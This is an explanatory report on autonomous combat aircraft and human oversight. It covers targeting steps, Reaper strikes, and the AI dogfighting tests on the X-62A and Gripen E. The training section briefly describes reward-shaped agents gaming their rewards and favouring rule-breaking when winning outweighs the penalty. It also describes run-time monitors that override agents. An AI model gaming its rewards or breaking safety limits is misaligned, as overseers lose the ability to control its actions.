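# AI-run combat aircraft and human oversight at the strategic level

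## What the combined system is, and where people could stand in its decisions

An uninhabited combat aircraft (UCAV), also called unmanned or uncrewed, is a reusable armed aircraft with no one on board. Cruise missiles and drones that destroy themselves by flying into their targets are not UCAVs because they can't be reused. Many UCAVs in service today are remotely piloted: a crew on the ground flies them and fires their weapons over a data link. An autonomous UCAV's own software would fly it, search with its sensors and choose its tactics, and could also pick out targets and attack them, within limits that people set beforehand. People would still decide whether, where and when to send it, and against what, but they would not approve each shot.

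No armed force has publicly fielded the whole combination, which is still a proposal. Its parts exist on different machines: armed aircraft that fire on a crew's order, software that has flown mock dogfights, and missile defences that can shoot under preset rules. Nobody can yet observe the combined system, so evidence on whether strategic-level oversight could serve the same purpose as approving each shot has to come from these parts.

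### Fifty years of armed aircraft without crews

The United States began testing weapons on pilotless aircraft in the early 1970s with the BGM-34 family, according to *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). The last version, the BGM-34C, never entered service, partly because its launch and recovery equipment was cumbersome and partly because the SALT II treaty of 1979 treated it as a cruise missile, so each one would have counted towards the American ceiling. An MQ-1 Predator first launched a Hellfire missile on 16 February 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by the end of that year.

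Boeing's X-45A and Northrop Grumman's X-47A, which first flew in May 2002 and February 2003, were jets meant for more demanding missions than the slow, crew-flown Predator. They came from separate Air Force and Navy projects, which the Pentagon merged in 2003. Officials were already considering having the weapons officer in the back seat of an F-15E fighter direct one or more UCAVs over a data link. The Pentagon ended the joint programme in 2006, and the Navy carried on alone with the larger X-47B, while Britain built a stealthy jet called Taranis. Joyce (2025), in *Beyond the buzzwords*, an article from the Australian Defence Force, points out that the X-47B and Taranis were technology demonstrators and never became production aircraft. The idea of directing UCAVs from a fighter continues in collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), which are partly autonomous UCAVs built to fly with crewed fighters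 and take orders from their pilots.

Definitions of "UCAV" differ. Mayer (2015), in *The new killer drones*, counts every large armed drone as a UCAV, including the remotely piloted MQ-9 Reaper. MacDonald and Howell, whose research dates from 2019, put the Reaper's class in another category and found that all UCAV projects were still in development. The claim that no UCAV had entered service by then therefore holds only under MacDonald and Howell's definition.

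Designers are moving beyond remote piloting mostly because the data link is vulnerable. Mayer writes that an enemy with modern defences can attack the ground stations, the communications satellites and the signals between them, as well as the slow aircraft itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the link as a tether, and most of today's uncrewed systems crash or drift off course when an enemy cuts it. An aircraft that can finish its mission without the link is very valuable in that kind of war, but it may also carry on when nobody can reach it.

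### Automation and autonomy

Joyce takes his definitions from the Australian Association for Uncrewed Systems. An automated system follows rules of the form "if X happens, do Y", while an autonomous system is given a goal and works out how to reach it in a complex environment. He argues that, by these definitions, most of what flies today is highly automated but not autonomous.

This distinction is useful, but less clean than Joyce suggests. He calls automation deterministic, yet a trained neural network with fixed settings can also give the same output for the same input every time. Its makers have no readable list of situations and responses, so they cannot look up what the program will do in a new situation. They have to test it and hope that the tests covered enough. That seems the more important difference for anyone who must set limits in advance.

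It also helps to consider autonomy task by task. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists tasks that AI might take over in a combat aircraft, including navigation, fuel use, target identification, target selection, engagement, weapons release and damage assessment after a strike, and argues that each raises separate legal and ethical problems. An aircraft can navigate autonomously while a person decides when to fire. The software is also layered, with flight control software keeping the aircraft stable in flight and mission autonomy software running above it to choose manoeuvres and tactics. Some companies now develop autonomous software for existing airframes, so an update could change an aircraft's degree of autonomy without changing its appearance.

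Barrie and colleagues place at the far end of the scale a weapon that needs no human support once deployed and has received only high-level mission command beforehand. They add that it must be able to recognise legitimate targets, and to abort if civilian casualties would be disproportionate to the military gain. This definition may be too demanding, because it excludes a crude machine that attacks without such judgement, even though people would have no more control over that machine's shots than over those of the more capable weapon.

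Joyce expects fully autonomous combat aircraft only in the 2040s. The obstacles he identifies are largely money, law and trust. A suitable jet engine alone costs about a million US dollars, and no internationally agreed framework covers a machine that decides to kill. He bases this date on driverless cars, which took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory in 1977 to taxis in Arizona. A single analogy is weak evidence for a forecast, and this one has little bearing on an air force that would accept a simpler aircraft with a narrower job.

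### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets. American airmen divide it into six steps, known as the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The formula goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, who said in October 1996 that early in the next century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts that "engage" and "assess" were added later. When considering human control, it helps to split "target" in two, because it covers both establishing what an object is and deciding to attack it.

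Suppose a UCAV patrols a valley where the enemy hides anti-aircraft missile launchers mounted on lorries.

- **Find.** Its receivers pick up a radar signal.
- **Fix.** It works out the position of the source closely enough to aim at it.
- **Track.** The vehicle drives off, and the sensors follow it.
- **Identify.** The vehicle may be a launcher, a decoy, a friendly lorry that has strayed, or a civilian one that was standing next to the launcher when the signal stopped.
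- **Decide.** Someone, or some program, checks the orders, looks at who else is nearby, picks a weapon and settles whether to attack.
- **Fire.** The missile leaves the aircraft.
- **Assess.** The sensors examine the result: whether the launcher still works, and what else the missile hit.

NATO allies disagree about which step of the targeting process should include identification. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy puts it in the "fix" step when a target turns up during a mission. Wherever identification happens, its mistakes carry into the later steps. If the software labels a civilian lorry as a launcher, accurate tracking and aim make the aircraft more likely to hit the lorry.

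Some targets never go through this sequence in the air. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, from dynamic targeting, for those that appear or become important after the day's orders have gone out. If a bridge is on the schedule, people have identified it and chosen to attack it before take-off. The launcher in the valley is a dynamic target, and this is the case in which a program's output would replace a person's judgement.

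The phrases "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in the decision to fire. With a person in the loop, the aircraft may do everything up to that decision but cannot fire without approval. With a person on the loop, it fires unless that person stops it. Out of the loop means that nobody takes part in the engagement once someone has activated the system, though people may still govern the mission. Software can find, fix and track targets in all three arrangements, so an aircraft may look very independent while a person still decides whether it fires.

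Writers use the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, which can mislead. Anderson (2025), in *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, describes a human "on the loop" who authorizes any attack. In the stricter usage, that person is in the loop. Joyce likewise calls the current collaborative aircraft "human-on-the-loop" systems and adds that they cannot yet make lethal decisions independently.

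A supervisor also needs time and a working link to use a veto. If the launcher is about to fire, or jamming has cut the connection, a supervisor who is formally on the loop cannot affect what happens next. Designers can reduce this problem by making the aircraft hold fire whenever it loses contact, but they then lose much of the benefit they wanted from autonomy.

### The levels of command above the shot

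Armed forces distinguish three levels of command. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders decide whether to fight, for what ends and under what restraints. At the operational level, a theatre commander and staff plan a campaign to achieve those ends. At the tactical level, crews and units do the fighting. For the patrol in the valley, the strategic decision might be to permit attacks on air defences in a border province and forbid any across the frontier. The operational decision would be to send four aircraft to that valley on Thursday night to hunt launchers. The tactical decision would be whether to attack a particular lorry at that moment.

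In American air doctrine, authority passes down a chain that ends with a person at a weapon. Staffs write an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours of flying. They begin detailed planning about 72 hours ahead, so about five orders are usually in different stages at once. After the joint force commander approves the planned missions, the air component commander passes engagement authority to the operators who carry them out. These operators must follow the order's special instructions, the airspace plan and the rules of engagement, which are a command's orders on when force may be used. An autonomous UCAV would have no such person at the weapon, so authority would have to rest with whoever approved or launched the mission. The last human decision could be hours old when the aircraft fired its missile.

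In strategic-level oversight, government and senior command determine whether, where, when and against what a system may fight, without approving each engagement. They would do this largely by setting mission limits before launch, such as the permitted target types, the area, the hours, the number of weapons and the conditions for recall. Anderson argues that much of the material for these limits already exists, since NATO's rules of engagement contain measurable items such as geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets, safe-distance charts and estimates of collateral damage. Some of these reflect political choices as well as legal ones. According to another reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, an entity may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons, so attacking it would not always break the law.

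A forbidden zone around a hospital is easy to put into code, but an order to fire only at vehicles that show hostile intent is not. The decision also changes when it moves up the chain of command. A pilot judges one lorry, whereas a general who sets mission limits approves attacks on a whole class of lorries, for an area and a period, without having seen any of them. Much of the dispute over "meaningful human control" is about whether that is enough. This standard requires people to keep enough understanding of a weapon, and influence over it, to answer for its use. Its details remain contested, and the Pentagon has its own rules in Directive 3000.09.

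The law of armed conflict sets three tests for an attack, whoever makes the decision. *Distinction* allows attackers to aim only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. *Precautions* require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

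Proportionality looks the hardest of these to settle before take-off. It weighs expected civilian harm, which a collateral damage estimate supplies, against the value of destroying this launcher tonight, which depends on the rest of the campaign and may change while the aircraft is in the air. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, holds that only human reasoning can make such assessments, though it adds "(not yet)" about what algorithms can do. A commander could avoid most of these judgments by setting a very strict limit, such as no shot if the sensors detect any civilian near the target. The aircraft would then leave some lawful targets alone, and civilians would be protected only as well as the sensors could detect them.

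### Is it a "system of systems"?

In engineering, a system of systems is a set of systems that interact to provide a capability none of them could provide alone. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, quotes this definition from an international standard and still relies on two criteria from Maier (1998), *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*. The first is operational independence, which means that if someone takes the whole apart, the components can still do useful work for their own users. The second is managerial independence, which means that the components do operate separately and their owners run them at least partly for their own purposes. People sometimes use the phrase more loosely, for a single aircraft that carries many functions.

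An air-defence network with no single acquisition or command authority passes Maier's test, because its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do work separately. An individual missile system fails because its motor, body and sensor do not. The network would also fail if one body bought it, ran it and carefully removed everything that let the parts work alone. Neither the system's complexity nor the distance between its parts affects the result.

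Like a missile, a single UCAV under one owner is not strictly a system of systems. Different companies may have built the aircraft's radar, engine and mission software, but separate suppliers are not enough to meet Maier's criteria, which require parts that keep operating separately.

People use "combined system" to mean that jobs once spread over crews, ground stations and other aircraft are coming together on board one aircraft. Part of this has already happened. As Mayer noted, an armed drone can find, fix and finish a target with a single platform. But it still depends on a team that launches and lands it near the war zone, a crew that flies it from a ground station that may be thousands of miles away, and analysts who study its camera footage. An autonomous UCAV would also take over much of these people's work.

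Maier described something similar in 1998 as one extreme of how to organise air defence. Each weapon has its own sensors and operates independently, "constrained only by predetermined rules-of-engagement". At the other extreme, a command centre fuses all the sensor data and directs every weapon. The centralised version can match weapons to targets across the whole battle, but too much information can overload it, and an enemy can cripple it by striking the command centre. The dispersed version survives that strike but lacks the view of the whole battle. An autonomous UCAV would involve the same trade-off, because an aircraft that can keep fighting after its headquarters goes silent could also keep fighting after headquarters has learned something that should have stopped it.

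The classification also affects how the system can be tested and changed. One owner can test a single aircraft from end to end and order a change to any part of it. SEBoK warns that this is often impossible with a true system of systems, where separate owners change their parts on separate schedules and the whole may behave unpredictably even if engineers understand every component. A lone autonomous UCAV would avoid this problem, but the problem would arise as soon as it flew with satellites, crewed fighters and allied aircraft, because such a group can satisfy both of Maier's criteria.

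## The MQ-9 Reaper: a crew decides every shot

With the MQ-9 Reaper, people still do nearly all the work that an autonomous UCAV would take over. The Reaper is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that can circle over one area for many hours. The US Air Force deliberately calls it "remotely piloted". According to a paper from the Mitchell Institute (2017), an American air power think tank, people had misread the older phrase "unmanned aerial systems" to mean that such aircraft ran themselves.

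### One strike, from detection to assessment

Two people fly a Reaper: a pilot and a sensor operator, who works the cameras. The pilot is usually an officer and the sensor operator is an enlisted airman, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes a third person in the control station, the mission intelligence coordinator, who connects the crew with the analysts.

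Suppose this crew is hunting the missile launcher in the valley. Signals analysts, perhaps on another continent, report a radar transmission, and the coordinator passes the position to the crew. The pilot steers towards it while the sensor operator searches with daylight and infrared cameras, finds a lorry under some trees and keeps the camera on it when it drives off. Video analysts watch and replay the same footage and type what they see into a chat window. They may disagree with the crew about whether the long object on the back of the lorry is a launch tube or a load of pipes.

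The decision to attack normally belongs to a commander outside the crew, who holds what American forces call target engagement authority. The commander may be in an operations centre or, when troops need help, close to the fighting. Staff estimate how far the blast would reach and who is within that range. A legal adviser gives an opinion on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but the commander decides. The rules of engagement set how senior the commander must be, and often require a more senior one if the strike is likely to kill more civilians. Humans therefore already oversee the Reaper at the strategic level, as well as approving each shot.

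Once the commander approves, the pilot fires. If the weapon is a laser-guided Hellfire missile, the sensor operator holds a laser spot on the lorry until impact, which can take up to about half a minute. If a child runs into view during that time, the sensor operator can still steer the missile towards empty ground by moving the spot. Afterwards the aircraft stays overhead, and the crew and analysts use its cameras to work out what the missile destroyed and whom it killed.

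### The staff behind one patrol

The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the jobs needed to watch one area for 24 hours. They add up to 212 people, only 28 of them pilots or sensor operators. Another 42 study video or intercepted signals, 77 do maintenance, and the remaining 65 lead, coordinate missions or work on weapons and tactics. The figures are more than ten years old, and because the staff work in shifts, far fewer than 212 are on duty at once.

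The list also gives a rough upper limit on how many jobs autonomy could eliminate. If software replaced every pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and analyst, 132 of the 212 people would remain. Most of them are mechanics and leaders, whom an autonomous aircraft would also need.

The Air Force has struggled to fill the crew jobs that software might take, which is another reason to want autonomy, besides the vulnerable data link. GAO measures demand in "combat lines", each of which keeps an aircraft over a region almost continuously. The Air Force flew 33 in 2008 and 60 in 2015. By September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 authorised posts, and 919 sensor operators for 1,277.

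### Delay on the satellite link

The U.S. Air Force divides each flight between a launch crew near the war zone and a mission crew in the United States. It says this lets it send fewer people abroad and control many flights from one place. The split also avoids the satellite delay during landing, when a late correction can wreck the aircraft.

Part of that delay comes from the distance the signal travels. A geostationary satellite sits about 35,800 km above the equator, so a signal that goes up to it and back down travels at least 71,600 km, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The crew must receive a picture before reacting to it, and their command must then travel back the same way, so the two trips take nearly half a second. Compressing the video, sending it along ground cables and displaying it add more time. The full delay varies, so the example below assumes two seconds and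 leaves out the crew's thinking time.

The distance covered before a command takes effect is relative speed multiplied by delay. A CBS report, WDEF's *U.S. military has lost 2 more MQ-9 Reaper drones*, gives the Reaper's top speed as about 300 mph and a fighter's as 1,200 to 1,900 mph. The table uses 1,200 mph for fighters. The speeds of the lorry and the slower jets are assumptions.

| Situation | Relative speed | Movement in two seconds |
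|---|---|---|
| Lorry driving at 40 mph | 18 m/s | 36 m |
| Two jets head-on, 500 mph each | 447 m/s | 0.9 km |
| Reaper and fighter head-on, 300 and 1,200 mph | 671 m/s | 1.3 km |
| Two fighters head-on, 1,200 mph each | 1,073 m/s | 2.1 km |

Over undefended ground, the crew can work with this delay. A parked lorry stays in place, the camera can automatically follow a moving one, and if the crew misses a chance to fire, the Reaper can circle and wait for another. In air combat, the opponent reacts to every move, and the remote pilot's screen would show it in a position it had already left. A fighter turning at 15 degrees per second will have turned 30 degrees before the pilot's response to the start of the turn reaches the drone.

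This is a strong argument for letting software fly the manoeuvres, but a much weaker one for letting it decide to fire. A long-range missile shot can take a minute or more to set up, so losing two seconds still leaves a person enough time to say yes or no. The argument for automatic firing has to rest on very short engagements or complete failure of the link.

### When the link fails

If a Reaper loses its link to the crew, its autopilot follows a preset route to a place where the crew can try to regain contact, or back towards base, and it does not attack anything on the way. The routine can fail. In September 2009 the Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and an American F-15E shot it down when it kept flying towards the border. An official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) said that some of the Reapers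 lost in the current war with Iran had crashed after their links failed.

Even when the routine works, an enemy protects the launcher in the valley just by jamming the link. The same jamming could keep an autonomous UCAV from receiving an order to come home.

### What air defences have done to the Reaper since 2023

The Reaper belongs to a generation of aircraft meant for wars against insurgents, but recent enemies have had better weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted more than 12 Reapers lost since late 2023 to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, according to a Russian summary of its reporting (Mail.ru's *СМИ*, 2026). Seven of those losses came in less than six weeks in spring 2025, and Fortune (2025) put their cost at more than $200 million. The Houthis had some success with passive sensors, which emit no radar signal that could warn the crew.

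Losses in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, have been much heavier. CBS reported 11 by 9 March. In April, Task & Purpose, a military news site, counted at least 16 shot down over Iran, and in May Stars and Stripes (2026) put total losses at 24. By 13 August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the total was at least 45, about a quarter of the roughly 185 Reapers the Air Force and Marine Corps owned before the war. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still gave 45 on 5 October, but it took the number from the August reporting, so the total may have risen since.

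Commanders accepted these losses partly because no one was on board. In March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* reported that the Reapers were finding and destroying missile launchers and had helped keep crewed fighters from being shot down over hostile territory. When Iran shot down an F-15E in April, rescuing its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS.

The losses are good evidence that the Reaper airframe does badly against modern air defences, but they are much weaker evidence about its crews and don't quite show that remote control is obsolete. Reapers fly slowly and often low, which makes them easy targets whether a person or software is flying them. The officials gave no figure for the aircraft that crashed after a link failure. One response is to buy cheaper aircraft. Responsible Statecraft quotes a July notice in which the Pentagon called reliance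 on "low-density, high-value" aircraft "unsustainable" and asked for designs that industry can build cheaply in large numbers.

### What the crew adds, and the Kabul strike

Software can already do some of a crew's flying and searching, but the crew's other contributions are harder to write into mission limits. People who have watched a street for days may know that children leave a school there at noon. They can doubt what the analysts tell them and ask for another look. A pilot can refuse an unlawful order, and American military law does not excuse someone who obeys a plainly unlawful one. After a bad strike, investigators can ask the people who took part what each of them believed at the time.

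Having a crew decide every shot does not always protect civilians. On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul were expecting a second attack on the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans three days earlier. Intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. The Americans followed one for about eight hours, using as many as six Reapers, and watched the driver load containers that they took for explosives. When he pulled into a courtyard, they fired a Hellfire missile. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

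The assessment after the strike was also wrong. Officers pointed to a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried a bomb, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". General Kenneth McKenzie, who ran American forces in the region, admitted on 17 September that it had been a mistake, but only after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. He thought a gas tank had probably caused the second blast.

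Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported that November. He found no violation of the laws of war, and blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The people watching the car had assumed from the start that it was the one they were looking for, and they interpreted everything they saw afterward to fit that assumption. A child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer would have had to be looking for one to notice. He recommended, among other things, measures against confirmation bias in the teams that run such strikes.

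A similar error occurred in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010 after hours of watching, so hurry alone cannot explain such errors. A crew in Nevada was using a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, to follow three vehicles near American troops. In this case, analysts in Florida did express doubt by reporting children among the passengers, but the crew played this down when they briefed the ground commander. He approved a helicopter attack that killed as many as 23 civilians. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated, called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional.

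Both cases are strong evidence that a person's approval does not make a strike safe. The people who approved the strikes made a real decision, with time and live video, but they were wrong about who was in the vehicles. Each additional person who shared that mistaken belief added very little protection.

These cases do not show that human approval is worthless. Bad strikes lead to investigations, while a strike that a crew calls off because something looks wrong usually leaves no public record. Nobody outside the armed forces can say how often that happens, so there is no public error rate for crews to compare with a machine's. It is also unclear whether an autonomous aircraft would have done better in Kabul. If a commander had sent one to attack a white Corolla that made certain stops, its orders would have contained the same false intelligence, and nobody with the power to stop the strike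 would have been watching the courtyard at the end. A strict rule against firing with any child in view might have saved the family, but only if the software had detected the child that the people missed.

Accountability for mistakes has also been mixed. After Uruzgan, the American commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers. After Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin decided not to punish anyone. But Said could at least ask the people involved why they had thought the car was a threat, and he based his recommendations on their answers. With an autonomous UCAV, an investigator could question the officer who approved the mission limits, but that officer might not know why the aircraft had selected that car.

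## The X-62A and Gripen E flights: AI pilots in air combat tests

Since December 2022, test teams have let onboard software fly full-size fighters in mock combat, first in the United States on the X-62A, a modified F-16, and then in Sweden on the Gripen E. Engineers call a program that chooses the manoeuvres an agent. Because the software runs on the aircraft, it avoids the satellite delay that would hamper a remote pilot in a dogfight. In each test, a pilot in the cockpit could take back control, and nobody fired a live missile.

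### How a program learns to dogfight

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The simulator then returns a new state and a reward, a number that is high for good results and can be negative for bad ones. Over a very large number of simulated fights, training shifts the program towards actions that earn more total reward. The result is a policy, which gives either one action or probabilities for several actions in every state.

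*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin entered in a 2020 competition. The agent's inputs included the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. Fifty times per simulated second, it set the throttle and the controls that roll, pitch and yaw an F-16. To imitate aiming a gun, the simulation made an aircraft damage its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of the attacker's nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so an attacker at 1,000 feet did four times as much damage as one at 2,500. An aircraft lost if its "health" ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

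A beginner almost never gets an opponent into that cone, so it would earn no rewards and have nothing to learn from. Lockheed's developers addressed this with reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for steps towards success, such as getting closer to the opponent. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that shaping often encourages behaviour that nobody intended. For example, an agent that earned points for sitting behind its opponent might stay there and never shoot. Their laboratory, at Johns Hopkins University, relied more on curriculum learning, which starts with easy tasks and makes them harder. It combined this with self-play, in which an agent fights earlier copies of itself. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the system stored a copy as a future opponent.

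Developers can handle safety rules in the same way, by subtracting points when an agent flies too low or too close to another aircraft. But if breaking a rule helps the agent win and winning earns more points than the penalty subtracts, training will favour breaking the rule. Test teams therefore also add separate software that can overrule the agent.

The Lockheed agent was a set of fairly simple neural networks that turned flight data into control movements. It had three policies for different kinds of position, and a fourth that chose between them. These agents are not chatbots, although Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, credits large language models with part of the recent progress in drone software.

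### AlphaDogfight, 2020

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether an AI agent could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered, from Lockheed Martin to small companies. According to DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory built the simulator, the leading agents were flying something like basic fighter manoeuvres after four months. In the final, in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign "Banger", and won all five fights. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

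The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position and movement, without sensor error, which was an advantage they would not have in a war. Banger's virtual-reality headset displayed similar information, but he had to read it and react, while the agents received it as numbers. Moscioni, who trained as a Navy pilot, adds that both sides flew the same type of aircraft and that Banger felt no g-forces. The lack of g-forces probably helped Banger, since hard turns in a real jet would have tired him.

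Heron's agent won mostly by shooting accurately as the two aircraft flew towards each other. A head-on attack at such short range leaves little room to avoid a collision, which does no damage in a simulator. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) explains that developers had not yet trained the agents to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from overstressing the jet. The 5–0 result is therefore good evidence that software can outmanoeuvre and outshoot an expert when it has perfect information and can ignore peacetime rules. One question for DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), was how much of that advantage would remain in a real aircraft.

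### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and its flight controls accept commands from an AI agent the way a simulator does. DARPA had planned to try the agents on small drones first but skipped that stage. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A over several days against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Search (2025) reports in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. The jet's existing flight control system turned those inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

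A policy trained in a simulator may come to depend on something the simulator gets wrong about the aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems in December but saw some differences from the simulations. The engineers dealt with these differences by repeatedly changing the software. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code across 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. They sometimes loaded new agents while the jet was in the air.

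Quick changes are useful in testing, but they would complicate oversight by senior commanders. A general who set mission limits based on last month's test results might be sending out an agent that has changed since then. Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for systems on which safe flight depends. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes him as saying this is because the agents are hard to understand and verify.

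In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks fighting a human-piloted F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. The accounts do not make clear whether that was each jet's speed or their closing speed. Even if it was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so a remote pilot with a two-second delay would have seen the pass only after it was over.

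Two pilots sat in the X-62A during these fights, watching its systems and switching between agents. They never had to take over, and the agents broke none of the training rules. This is good evidence that an agent can fly close to another aircraft safely under careful supervision, but weaker evidence about how often an agent would fail. Even a record of no takeovers in all 21 flights would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about one takeover in every eight flights. The software also changed constantly, so the flights did not all test the same agent. The official accounts leave out how often automatic safety software stepped in.

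The Air Force and DARPA also refused to say how often the agent won. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, one of the developers, told The War Zone that his company's AI pilot wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements, but he did not say against whom or under what conditions. Without a published score, outsiders cannot tell from the flights whether an agent fights better than a trained pilot in a real jet.

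The programme's main aim was to build trust. Frank Kendall, then the Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A under an agent's control on 2 May 2024. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory behind the AlphaDogfight simulator, says the flight followed a battery of tests. In a related experiment, researchers fitted sensors to the cockpits of L-29 training jets to measure pilots' bodily reactions while software did the dogfighting and the pilots did other work. These readings can indicate whether a pilot trusts an agent, but not whether that trust is justified. Brigadier General Doug Wickert, whose test wing is based at Edwards, where the X-62A flies, has acknowledged that AI can do "unexpected things" in flight.

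### Run-time safety monitors

Engineers cannot check in advance everything that a learned policy might do, so they use run-time assurance. This puts a simpler program between the agent and the aircraft to check each command and step in when the aircraft nears a limit. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system already works like this for human pilots. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The X-62A had "safety trips" against collisions and dangerous manoeuvres, with further rules on the use of weapons. The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent.

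An abrupt takeover may ruin a manoeuvre that was still safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. Many times a second, it predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level turn back the way it came. It then finds the smallest margin, h, that the aircraft would have from any limit during that turn. Finally, it mixes the pilot's command with the escape command:

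command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the monitor starts to act. When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has nearly full control. As h falls to zero, λ rises to one and the escape manoeuvre takes over completely.

The monitor has to predict the jet's path because a fast jet cannot turn on the spot. The radius of a level turn is V² / (g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 500 mph and a bank angle of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.9 km. A jet flying straight at a border would have to start turning at least that far away, plus the short distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

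Over five flights, the test pilots tried to break limits on g-forces, altitude and position. In one test, a pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the monitor kept the jet between them. All 14 tests succeeded, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues also prove mathematically that the method keeps an aircraft within its limits, but the proof holds only as far as their model is accurate, and the model treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind.

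A human was flying in all of these tests. The method works the same way whether a human or an AI agent gives the commands, so a pilot trying to break the limits is a fair stand-in for a badly behaved agent. An agent could still react differently when the monitor changed its commands, particularly if its developers had trained it without a monitor.

The monitor is the most useful result of the X-62A flights for strategic-level oversight. A government could use a monitor to enforce a ban on crossing a frontier, even if it did not understand how the agent chooses its manoeuvres. However, the aircraft would need to know its position. Search notes that if an aircraft loses GPS, its backup navigation may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, so after three hours it could be more than 4 km from its calculated position. Planners would therefore have to set the limit well short of the frontier.

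The monitor can enforce a limit only if it can calculate how close the aircraft is to breaking it, for example by measuring the distance to a border. To enforce an order not to attack civilian aircraft, it would need another program to identify them, and it would repeat that program's mistakes.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

The Swedish tests moved to fights beyond visual range, in which pilots rely on sensors and missiles. The outcome depends largely on when they close in, fire and turn away from incoming missiles. Helsing, a German defence company, built an agent called Centaur for this kind of combat and worked with Saab, the Gripen's maker, to install it. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the project. Helsing (2025) claims that Centaur can gain decades of simulated combat experience in as little as 24 hours. Gaining twenty years of experience in a day would mean simulating combat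 about 7,300 times faster than real time, presumably by running many fights at once.

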